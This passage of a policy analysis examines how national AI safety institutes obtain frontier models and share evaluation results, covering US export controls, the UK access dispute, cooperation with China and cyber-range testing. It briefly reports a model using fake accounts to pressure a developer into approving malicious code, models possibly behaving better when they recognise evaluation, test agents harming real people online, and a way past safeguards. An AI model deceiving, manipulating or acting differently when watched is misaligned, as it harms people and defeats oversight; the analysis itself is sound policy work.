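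Such a law might do little for pre-deployment access. No power station relies on a model that its developer hasn't released, so the government might have to demand access to the new model on the grounds that the company already supplies an older one. Enforcement is also difficult, since most leading developers are based in the United States or China. Britain's main leverage is access to its market, but a company could avoid the duty by releasing its model there later or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The British delays happened without a law on access to frontier models, so the figures can't show how many more such a law would cause.

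A company can also obey the law and still be unhelpful. A court can order it to provide access to a model, but can't easily make its engineers mention a weakness that nobody has asked about. If a new duty replaced a friendly relationship with a formal one, the institute might gain guaranteed access but lose some of the explanations that help it interpret the results. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* notes a debate over whether to create a frontier AI regulator soon or to wait because safety standards are still immature. It mentions interim powers for ministers as one possibility.

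Even a perfect access law would not settle what the institute may tell other countries. It might make sharing harder, because governments usually attach strict confidentiality rules to information they legally compel others to provide. According to Telecompaper, the British proposals would restrict international sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. If that limit applied to what the institute learned from compulsory tests, it would exclude Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, although all four belong to the Network.

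The most promising law would therefore be narrow. It could require a minimum period of access before a frontier model goes on sale in Britain, leave deeper technical cooperation voluntary, and state which results the institute may share and with whom. Developers would still control their training methods, but they could no longer punish the institute for passing on a safety finding. The law would apply only to developers that want British customers, and it couldn't stop the US government from asking American companies to stay away.

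## Competition between governments, including allies

A developer willing to give its model to a foreign institute may still hold back because its own government objects. Governments withhold AI models and findings from other countries for three main reasons: to stay ahead of a rival, to protect secrets about weapons or cyber defence, and to secure their own systems before anyone else learns how to attack them.

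| Motive | What the government withholds | From whom | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a lead | Anything that would speed up a competitor's models | Rivals, and sometimes allies with AI companies of their own | When the competitor catches up |
| Protecting secrets | Knowledge of weapons, networks and defences behind a test | Anyone without a security clearance | Often not for decades |
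| Securing home systems first | A new model that can find software flaws, and the flaws it finds | Every other country, including close allies | When the government has repaired its systems |

Suppose an institute tests a model on a replica of the network that controls its country's power grid, and the model breaks in through a previously unknown flaw in a common type of router. The developer's training method would help a rival company catch up, and the grid's layout would help an enemy for as long as the grid exists. The router flaw is dangerous only until engineers repair it, but allies who use the same routers urgently need to know about it. The government could tell them about the flaw as soon as it has a fix, without ever showing them the grid's layout.

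Outsiders often can't tell which motive is behind a decision, and a government that wants a commercial lead may prefer to cite security. The security explanation becomes harder to believe if a restriction continues long after the government has finished its repairs.

### Where rivals could cooperate

Bucknall and colleagues examined cooperation on AI safety between geopolitical rivals, with the United States and China as their main example. Rivals have often worked together on strategic technology when both stood to gain. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, which reduced the risk that uncertainty would lead to conflict. The American and Russian space agencies pooled their skills on the International Space Station. Rivals have similar reasons to cooperate on AI, since an unsafe system built in one country can do damage in another.

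The paper describes four risks of such cooperation:

- It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones.
- It could help a rival catch up with the leader.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology. To estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers may need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm.

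Bucknall and colleagues then judged how far each risk applies to four areas of safety work.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
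| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols have the lowest ratings because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Two governments can agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how well a developer should protect its weights, without describing their own defences. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to promote their own interests.

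Verification could cover such facts as how much computing power went into training a model. The parties can agree in advance which facts to check, so neither has to reveal much else. Aircraft flown under the Open Skies treaty, for instance, carried only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. But an inspector in a data centre might notice what security systems it uses. A country that helped design the checking method could also build in a secret way to cheat. The paper suggests developing these methods in public and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

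If governments share infrastructure, a partner could use computers meant for safety research to build something dangerous, or tamper with the common software. General testing programs, such as the UK institute's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, are easier to share because they probably reveal nothing sensitive about either country.

Evaluation is the institutes' main work and one of the harder kinds of work for rivals to share. Techniques for eliciting a model's abilities can become product features. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since written the instruction into their reasoning models' standing prompts. A good test can also help someone who wants a dangerous model to measure their progress. Tests of weapons and hacking draw on specialist knowledge that governments guard closely. Rivals could more easily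 cooperate on tests for false or biased answers, or for performance in many languages.

These ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and none is worse than "moderate", so the paper doesn't rule anything out. It also leaves the benefits of cooperation to later research, although the acceptable level of risk depends on them. Even a minimal risk is too much for a document that nobody will use, but a moderate one may be worth taking to prevent a catastrophe.

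Some of these risks are smaller among allies. Close allies already exchange military secrets, and a partner with no frontier developer of its own has less use for a training method. However, in 2026 Washington cited a fifth risk against its closest ally: that a partner might get a powerful model before the United States had secured its own systems.

### The June 2026 export-control order

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. These included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that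 a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said in a notice reproduced by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The company, which has an interest in playing down the danger, said the technique amounted to asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the warning had apparently come from Amazon, and called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold.

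The legal basis was also uncertain. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether this rule covers a customer who uses a model online, since the customer has only potential access to answers the model has not yet written. The Commerce Department could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

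Anthropic mentioned no exception in the order for friendly governments. The UK institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but the order, read literally, then barred the institute's British staff from using the model.

European Union bodies were in the same position. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic could not have given Mythos 5 to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, so Washington was responsible for any delay in that period. A delay before or after those dates could also have come from Anthropic, which decides which organisations to admit to its restricted models. The two causes soon became hard to separate, because by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

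The June order was a formal act that the company could publicise, but later controls are harder to examine. In early August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most advanced models but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called it voluntary "in name only". Two months later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Until Washington answers, a foreign institute can't know whether to plan for early access to the next American model.

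### The dispute over British access

Around the start of September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK institute. This was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The model is designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and is available only to approved users. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations had access, and that it was working with the US government to include foreign partners as quickly as possible. In the same week, the UK institute tested OpenAI's new Astra model, whose cybersecurity abilities OpenAI rates as "critical".

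On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to the summary *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

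The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarised the story as saying that the UK institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied privately. The Straits Times reported that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters.

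Some of this is on the record. Anthropic announced the limit to US organisations, and Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model. Narayan later described the government's negotiations to Parliament. The reports of the White House request rely on anonymous sources. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and the senior official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), and Bloomberg's British source was also unnamed. Still, the request almost certainly happened, because people in two governments told two news organisations the same thing.

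Whether the request caused Anthropic's decision is less certain. Stan repeats Politico's wording that Anthropic "appears" to have agreed, while Butcher says an order prompted the company to restrict the model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and nobody has published the request or its date. The company mentioned coordinating with the US government, which makes the connection likely but doesn't show whether officials insisted or Anthropic volunteered.

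The length of the exclusion is also uncertain. The Politico and Telegraph stories were seventeen days apart, but those are the dates when newspapers learned of the decisions. The exclusion may have started before the Politico story, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 at least five weeks before the reported reversal and the UK institute would normally have had the model before release. The day the institute could start work may also differ from the date the Telegraph gave for the news of the reversal.

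The official's claim that the policy was consistent is also hard to check. The UK institute worked on Fable 5 before its launch in June and on Astra in September. Both cases would fit a rule that American testers go first, if the Americans had already finished, but not a general ban on British testing. The policy may therefore have changed over the summer or applied more strictly to Anthropic.

### What the two cases show

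In June the US Commerce Department sent a letter limiting what a company could give to foreigners, and in September a White House office reportedly made a request that apparently had the same effect. Neither case shows one institute refusing to share its findings with another. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but there is no public evidence that it made either decision or withheld a test result from the UK.

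An institute that never receives a model has no findings of its own to share. Much of the debate about sharing, including Thurnherr's three questions, is about who else may see information that an institute already holds. Without early access to Mythos 5.1, the British institute could produce no pre-release findings for its own ministers or for partners in Tokyo or Nairobi. Restricting one well-connected institute's access can therefore reduce what every other member of the Network learns.

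The cases also suggest that security officials may decide what "as appropriate" means. The Network's members are governments and the EU, and an institute's scientists may have little say once a security office is involved. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a RUSI commentary, describes the question of access moving from open politics into the narrower field of national security. Security officials can decide quickly, but they seldom publish their criteria.

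### The case for reviewing models at home first

A government has a duty to protect its own hospitals, power stations and military networks. If a new model can find flaws in their software, each additional person who uses it before the flaws are fixed could be the source of a leak. The home government is also best placed to act on the flaws, because it can order its agencies to install fixes and speak directly to the developer. Offering Mythos 5.1 to American defenders first is consistent with the duty to protect domestic systems. One of Anthropic's two access schemes for the model is for security professionals doing defensive work.

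The delay can also be short. If the British institute receives the model after a two-week American review, it has less time but can still examine the model independently before release.

The argument is weaker as a reason to exclude the British institute altogether. Testing over a secure connection adds little to the risk of model theft, and developers' own weak security is probably a bigger problem. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK institute, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. British testers might still see a flaw in an American network before the US government had repaired it, but they might also be the ones who find it. Keeping them out until the Americans finish delays any such discovery.

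The restriction was also broader than its stated purpose. Securing computer systems is a reason to delay hacking tests, but not tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or how it behaves when nothing indicates that it is being monitored. Those tests are important for a model built partly for the life sciences. The US government could have let the British institute start with them while American testers ran the hacking tests, although anyone with access to the model could also have tried other things.

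Timing becomes a serious problem if countries insist on testing a model one after another. If an American review took the full month allowed and a British evaluation then took 20 working days, the length in the EU guideline, the process would last about two months. A developer with impatient customers would probably release the model before the British team had finished. Testing in parallel would take half as long, and each government could promise to report any flaw in the other country's systems privately and immediately.

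Other governments can use the same argument. If Britain found a flaw in a widely used operating system, it could secure its own ministries before telling Washington, and Japan could do the same to both with a flaw it found. Most countries run much of the same software, so each would leave its allies exposed while it made its own repairs. The rule therefore works badly when every country follows it, even if it looks prudent for the country with the best models.

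### What allies lose

The most direct loss from competition between governments is a second opinion on test results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that during one British evaluation, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and the UK institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. One explanation is better training. The other is that the newer models recognised that they were being evaluated, in which case they might behave worse in real use. If only one team had interpreted the results, customers and other governments might never have heard that there were two explanations.

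A second team is worth having even if it is weaker than the first, and it adds more if it uses different methods. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an American team misses a dangerous flaw 20% of the time and a British team misses it 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of cases. But teams that share methods also miss some of the same flaws. If the British team always misses half of the flaws that the Americans miss, and misses the other half 30% of the time, both teams miss the flaw in 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 13%, of cases. That is still well below the 20% that the American team would miss alone.

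The American institute could provide some of this independent scrutiny, since it doesn't work for the developer. But allies benefit only if it shares its findings with them, and it had stopped publishing its research by November. An ally would also have to trust a government that wants its own companies to succeed. Britain has commercial interests too, but its institute has less reason to protect the leading developers because fewer of them are British.

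The loss of trust is harder to measure. The June order alarmed foreign governments about relying on American AI, because Washington seemed ready to withdraw access case by case, according to Tech Policy Press. In September, Anthropic's decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models, Ruberry reported. An ally with such fears might spend more on its own models, buy Chinese ones, or pass laws to demand access, and the United States would lose some influence in each case.

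Trust between the British and US governments has survived. Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, quotes a description of the institute's partnership with the US government as "very robust", built on Britain's place in the Five Eyes. The US government also reversed its September decision within weeks. A smaller ally might have waited longer, since even Britain needed a minister to lobby before it recovered access it had considered routine, and Kenya and Singapore have no comparable intelligence ties to the United States.

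On the evidence so far, the United States can justify a short head start on cyber tests, but not an open-ended exclusion of its allies. Washington could help allies tell the two apart by publishing a maximum length for its review and the kinds of testing they may start immediately, without revealing anything about a model. Governments would still need an exception for emergencies, and a future administration could ignore the rule, but in either case allies would know that something unusual had happened.

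### Sharing safety findings with China

China is outside the Network, so it isn't entitled to what members agree to share and relies mainly on what they publish. Chinese developers such as Moonshot release the weights of leading models, which the British and American institutes can download and test without permission, while Chinese testers don't have the same access to closed American models. When the two institutes published their findings on Kimi K3, they gave Moonshot a free outside assessment of its product.

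Bucknall and colleagues found that American researchers write more AI safety papers with Chinese researchers than with those of any other foreign country, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. The two governments have been more cautious. The American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024 specifically to discuss it. That November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China was also one of 30 countries that took part in an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the UK institute's parent department. The report reviewed existing research, so nobody had to reveal unpublished test results.

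To exchange information with China, an institute would first need a suitable counterpart there, and neither the Chinese AI Safety Network nor the new cooperation organisation in Shanghai is an obvious one. A British official with an urgent warning might do better to contact the Chinese government or the developer directly.

The argument for sharing some findings with a rival has four premises:

1. An accident or attack involving a Chinese model could harm people in other countries.
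2. Some findings would help China prevent it without making Chinese models much more capable.
3. China would have its own reasons to act on them.
4. It would otherwise learn them too late.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. A criminal in London can misuse a Chinese open-weight model as easily as a criminal in Shanghai, and a hidden flaw in a model would also harm the British companies that use it. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones, and advises Britain not to follow if Washington tightens its restrictions on Chinese AI. Members of the Network may therefore disagree about how far China is a rival or a supplier.

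The second premise holds for only some findings. In the invented hacking test, an institute could tell Chinese testers about the faulty time limit but keep the elicitation recipe to itself. An institute could also warn that models of a certain ability have begun to give useful help with a dangerous biological task, and that developers should test for this before releasing weights, without naming the pathogen or describing the steps. The warning would still confirm that such help is possible, which is of some use to a malicious reader.

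The third premise depends mainly on China's own interest. When the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks on nuclear weapons, it didn't have to rely on Soviet goodwill, because the Soviet leadership also wanted to prevent an unauthorised launch. Advice on stopping a model from helping terrorists is similar, since a terrorist could attack China too. Advice to delay a popular product is different, because the delay would hurt Moonshot and help its American competitors, and Chinese officials might reasonably suspect a trick. An institute could include enough evidence for them to check the warning themselves, but better evidence usually reveals more about how to cause the harm.

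The fourth premise depends on timing. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, so an institute that tests a closed American model may see a dangerous ability well before an open-weight developer's models have it. Warning the developer while it can still add safeguards or withhold the weights could prevent harm that nobody can undo after release. If Chinese researchers have already found the same problem, the warning is of little use to them, but it also reveals little.

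Sharing even harmless information with China could jeopardise the British institute's early access to models, which depends on American companies and, as September showed, on the White House. A finding from a confidential test of an American model would be a poor choice for a first exchange, because the institute could lose access to the next model if it told Beijing. Britain has more freedom with what it learns from Chinese open-weight models. It could, for example, privately report a flaw in Kimi K3 to Moonshot without revealing anything that an American developer had supplied.

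Granados Hernández reports a view from the London discussion that safety warnings could go to China if the risk is catastrophic, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon. That threshold is sensible for now. Governments could agree in advance on a channel for these warnings, including who may send one and how the recipient can ask questions. They could first test the channel with something harmless, such as a shared definition of an AI incident, which is in the area that Bucknall and colleagues consider safest for rivals to cooperate on.

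## Evaluation results: how much detail, how soon and through which channel

The sensitivity of a test result depends on how much detail it contains, when it arrives and who else can read it. A warning to another government about the same finding can be one sentence or thousands of pages long. This is one reason Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share the results of tests on released models.

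### Four versions of the same finding

In the invented hacking test, the model completed 19 of 40 tasks. The institute could report this in four ways.

| Version | What a partner learns | What a rival learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict: "The model can carry out much of a break-in without human help" | Whether to worry | The product is good at hacking, and probably at programming | The model is worth trying |
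| Score: 19 of 40, against 11 for the previous model | How fast the developer is improving | How its own model compares | Roughly how often to expect success |
| Description of failures: the model finds flaws well but loses track of stolen passwords | Which defences to strengthen first | Which weakness to avoid in its own model | Which steps need a human or an extra tool |
| Full transcript | Enough to check the score and find errors in the test | Samples of the model's work, which could help train an imitation | Working instructions for the tasks it completed |

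A verdict is the easiest version to share, but it does not show how close the model came to a threshold. Suppose an institute calls a model dangerous if it completes at least 20 of 40 tasks. One model completes 19, and its successor completes 21. A partner that saw only the two verdicts might think the danger had grown sharply, although the difference could easily be chance. If the tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of the first score is √(0.475 × 0.525 ÷ 40), or about 8 percentage points, so the first model's true ability could plausibly correspond to anything from 13 to 25 tasks.

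An institute can also reveal a finding by accident. If it normally sends partners a reassuring note before each launch but one time sends nothing, they will guess that it found something serious. The institute would avoid this by sending a short note on a fixed schedule and using the same wording whenever details must wait.

More detail usually means more risk, but a short description of a model's failures can sometimes be riskier than a table of scores. An attacker who knows that the model loses track of passwords, for example, could write a small program to store them. The same description may be the most useful part of the results for a partner, because it shows which attacks will become easier once a developer fixes the weakness.

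Institutes often publish scores and keep the tasks private. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also gave the number of runs and the token limit, so other testers could interpret the figure without seeing the tasks.

### When to share a result

Early results are most valuable to someone who can still act on them. Before launch, a developer can add safeguards or postpone the release. A foreign government usually can't stop the launch, but it can tell hospitals and power companies to update their software. An institute that only wants to plan next year's research loses little by waiting a month.

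The testing of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026 is unusually well documented. The dates below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) and the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a private evaluator that tests whether models could help someone misuse biology.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access to the model |
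| 30 October | SecureBio gives OpenAI its preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| 10–13 November | The UK institute runs its hacking test |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report to OpenAI |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 1 December | The UK institute publishes its results |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes its results |

SecureBio's early findings led OpenAI to change its model. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with the full public safeguards had always refused these requests, so ordinary users would probably never have encountered the weakness. But if OpenAI had first read about it on 2 December, it could have fixed the model only after launch.

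If someone had leaked the preliminary findings on 31 October, competitors would have learned that OpenAI was preparing a new flagship model and that one layer of its safeguards was weak. Attackers would have had no access to the model, and the weakness was soon gone. The leak could also have misled foreign institutes about the product that went on sale. An institute that shares an early result therefore needs to say which version it tested and send a correction if the developer changes the model.

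The British institute also tested a pre-release version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Guardian it then launched the model with tighter safeguards on high-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The test may have prompted these changes, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

The practice of testing models before launch and publishing the results afterwards dates from the joint US-UK tests of late 2024. The two institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October and published their results four weeks later, on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the joint results followed 13 days later. Two governments could therefore examine an unreleased model together, while the rest of the Network, as far as is publicly known, had to wait for publication.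 The gap between release and publication was 14 days for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the practice has changed little in two years.

An institute's results can reach the public sooner through the developer's launch documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on the UK institute's evaluations of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and of how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. The developer has already agreed to publication, but it controls the document and could give an awkward finding less prominence.

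The hacking results for GPT-6 Astra appeared almost three months after its system card. The delay may have been due to secrecy, or the test, which the institute had spent five months building, may not have been ready in September.

### The December 2026 report on Zero Energy

Zero Energy is the UK institute's hardest simulated network. It imitates the systems of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and use a way in by itself when the designers haven't planted one. The institute built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

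*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the technical report in detail. The network has separate sections for corporate systems, management and research. Each model started on a computer with network access but no login details. Its only instruction was to take over the research section by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated fault ended the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

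These figures are much more useful to a partner than a verdict that the models can break into the network. The number of runs, for instance, helps a partner estimate how reliable the attack is. Twelve successes out of 12 don't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of doing that well. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a partner that repeated the test with a limit of 50 million, as in some of the institute's earlier hacking tests, would cut off at least half of the runs before they succeeded.

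The institute also disclosed that it had misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, like an attacker who already had a foothold. A partner that saw only the scores might have told its ministers that the models could break in from the open internet. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the test will measure attacks starting outside and inside the network separately.

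The institute was less specific about some of the models' methods. According to Zorz, the models used protocol analysis, cryptography and knowledge of how operating systems work internally, and they built or repaired their own tools. Defenders can learn from this what skills the models have, but an attacker couldn't use it to repeat the break-in. A partner would need the exact route to check whether its own networks are vulnerable. If that route depends on a flaw in widely used software, the institute should share it only through a secure channel until the software's maker has fixed the flaw.

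Other gaps come from the test itself:

- The network had automated defences but nobody watching for intruders.
- The institute had switched off one set of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation.
- There were no cloud services or real users.
- The institute didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.
- It hasn't yet tested other developers' models on this network.

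Someone would have to run more tests to fill these gaps, so a partner couldn't fill them by asking for a longer report. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on, as in public use. That warning belongs beside the score even in the shortest version, because a foreign official could otherwise easily mistake a test of ability for a test of the public product.

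### Forecasts and incident reports

A forecast can be as vague as "progress is faster than we expected" or as exact as a date and a probability. A vague forecast is safe to share widely. The UK institute has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year, according to Thesis9, and partners can act on that without knowing the reasons. An exact forecast may reveal a confidential result. If an institute suddenly moved its estimate of when models will gain a dangerous ability from next summer to next month, readers would suspect it had just tested an unreleased model. Publishing forecasts on a fixed schedule would make such changes harder to trace to a particular test.

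Incident reports are often more urgent, because other institutes may be about to make the same mistake. On 28 July 2026, the UK institute discovered that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken harmful action against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute had given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* says the problem affected 10 of 122 runs and that staff contained it within about an hour of discovering it.

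The institute published the report a week later. Other institutes running similar tests needed the basic warning much sooner, and a message advising them to check their agents' internet access would have revealed almost nothing about the models. Transcripts are more sensitive, partly because they could identify the people the agents targeted. An institute using Thurnherr's questions about companies and national security could easily overlook those people's privacy.

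### Ways to reveal less

Institutes can choose from several methods of passing on a result without exposing everything behind it.

| Method | What it protects | Main cost | Have institutes used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Dangerous steps, test questions and company secrets | Partners can't check the missing parts | Yes: UK AISI publishes average scores without the tasks |
| Delay | Launch plans and flaws that still need fixing | The result may come too late to be useful | Yes, in both 2024 and 2026 |
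| Bilateral agreement | Material that only a close ally should see | Other members learn less | Yes: Britain has worked this way with the US and Canada |
| Membership tiers | The Network's most sensitive files | Lower tiers may feel excluded | Proposed, but not publicly adopted |
| Running a partner's test | The model | The host does the work and sees the test | Britain and Canada are exploring coordinated tests, which could include this |
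| Secure computing environment | Both the model and the test | Mistakes are harder to find | The US institute has begun research |
| Staff exchange | Files, which stay where they are | Visitors remember what they see | Britain and Canada are exploring it |

Redaction is easy, but several redacted versions can together reveal more than any one of them. Suppose an institute publishes a score of 19 out of 40, then sends a partner a version that omits six tasks about power-grid equipment and gives a score of 16 out of 34. The partner can subtract one score from the other to learn that the model completed three of the six omitted tasks. Institutes therefore need to track what they have already released.

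Delay works best when something will happen in the meantime, such as a launch or a software fix. It helps less with instructions for making a pathogen, which may be just as dangerous next year. An institute can also delay only part of a document. For example, it can publish what it learned about a faulty time limit in an evaluation before it publishes the model's score.

### Close allies and membership tiers

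Britain and Canada announced a renewed AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the countries will establish regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods, and will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They also plan to work on common security standards, but have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

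Using two channels makes sense because it lets officials protect the few secret documents without treating the rest as secret. The Five Eyes already have procedures for handling secret material, so Britain and Canada don't need new ones. But secret reports may be hard to use if the scientists who understand them lack security clearance. Six of the Network's ten members are also outside the Five Eyes: the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The announcement doesn't mention company secrets, so it's unclear whether Britain needs a developer's permission before sending Canada a confidential result.

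In 2024, IAPS proposed a tiered Network. Core members, which have well-resourced institutes, would have full access and a vote. Associate members, whose AI safety work is less developed or whose cybersecurity is weaker, would get selected material and take part in working groups without a vote. Observers, which could include companies, universities and other governments, would join particular projects.

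With tiers, members would not have to negotiate access to each document, and a small country could join without receiving the most dangerous files. But one ranking would have to cover every subject. Kenya might know more about Swahili-language fraud than any core member but have no need for files on biological weapons. A separate list of recipients for each subject would suit such cases better but take more work to maintain. IAPS also acknowledged that some countries might be unhappy with their status.

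IAPS also suggested that the Network could eventually have a central body to pass information between members. It cited the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, as an example of how governments can support secure exchange. A central body could apply the same rules to every member, but anyone who broke into it might get all the members' secrets at once.

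### Testing without handing over the model

Sometimes an institute needs answers to its own questions more than it needs a partner's results. Suppose Kenya's institute has written a test of whether models help with mobile-payment fraud. It could send the test to the British institute, where staff with early access to an unreleased model would run it and return the score. Kenya would learn something about the model without getting access to it.

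The Kenyan team would have to trust that the British had run the test correctly. It could check by asking the British to run the test on an open-weight model too, then running the same test in Nairobi. If the two institutes got similar scores for the open-weight model, their set-ups probably matched. This wouldn't detect every problem with the closed-model test, and the British staff would still see Kenya's questions. The British would also have less time for their own tests, which matters when a developer allows only a few days.

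A secure computing environment could keep the test secret as well. In one design, the developer and the tester each send encrypted material to a protected part of a computer. The software there runs the test and releases only an agreed result, such as a score. The hardware can also produce a signed record of which software ran, so neither side has to rely on the other's account. The American institute is researching this kind of evaluation with OpenMined, as described earlier.

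The agreed result has to be narrow, or testers could use the model's answers to distill it. But testers may not be able to find the cause of an error from a score alone, as the mathematics problems in the Network's first joint exercise showed. A sensible compromise would be to practise on a public model with full logs, then switch to the closed model and release only the score.

Staff exchanges work better for findings that are hard to write down. A Canadian scientist who spent three months with the British team could see how it decides whether a failure is real, and could ask about details that no report would include. Even if the files stayed in London, the scientist would go home remembering what was in them, and might later find it hard to say which ideas came from a confidential test. Small institutes would also struggle to spare an experienced tester for that long.

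### A centre for AI threat information

Test results are more useful to governments that know who might exploit the model's capabilities. An institute may find that a model can help with a particular biological technique, while an intelligence agency knows that a hostile group is trying to learn it. If neither tells the other, both may underestimate the danger.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre for the United States, an office where different organisations combine what they know about a threat. Hersman's main example of the need for one is the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Government and industry had no shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went along, which Hersman calls a "pickup game".

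Hersman expects the next crisis to be harder if it involves biology. Companies and governments already have ways to warn each other about cyberattacks, which are common. Biological attacks are rare, government and AI companies have no established channel for warning each other about them, and much of the relevant intelligence is highly classified. Other American think tanks have made similar suggestions, such as IAPS's call for a single federal point for collecting information about AI risks.

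Such a centre could tell testers which abilities matter most without naming the group that wants them, and could tell intelligence agencies when a model becomes good enough to change what that group can do. But companies might be reluctant to take part while their trust in the government is low, as Hersman says it has been since June. They might fear that an early warning about their model would lead to another order to withdraw it.

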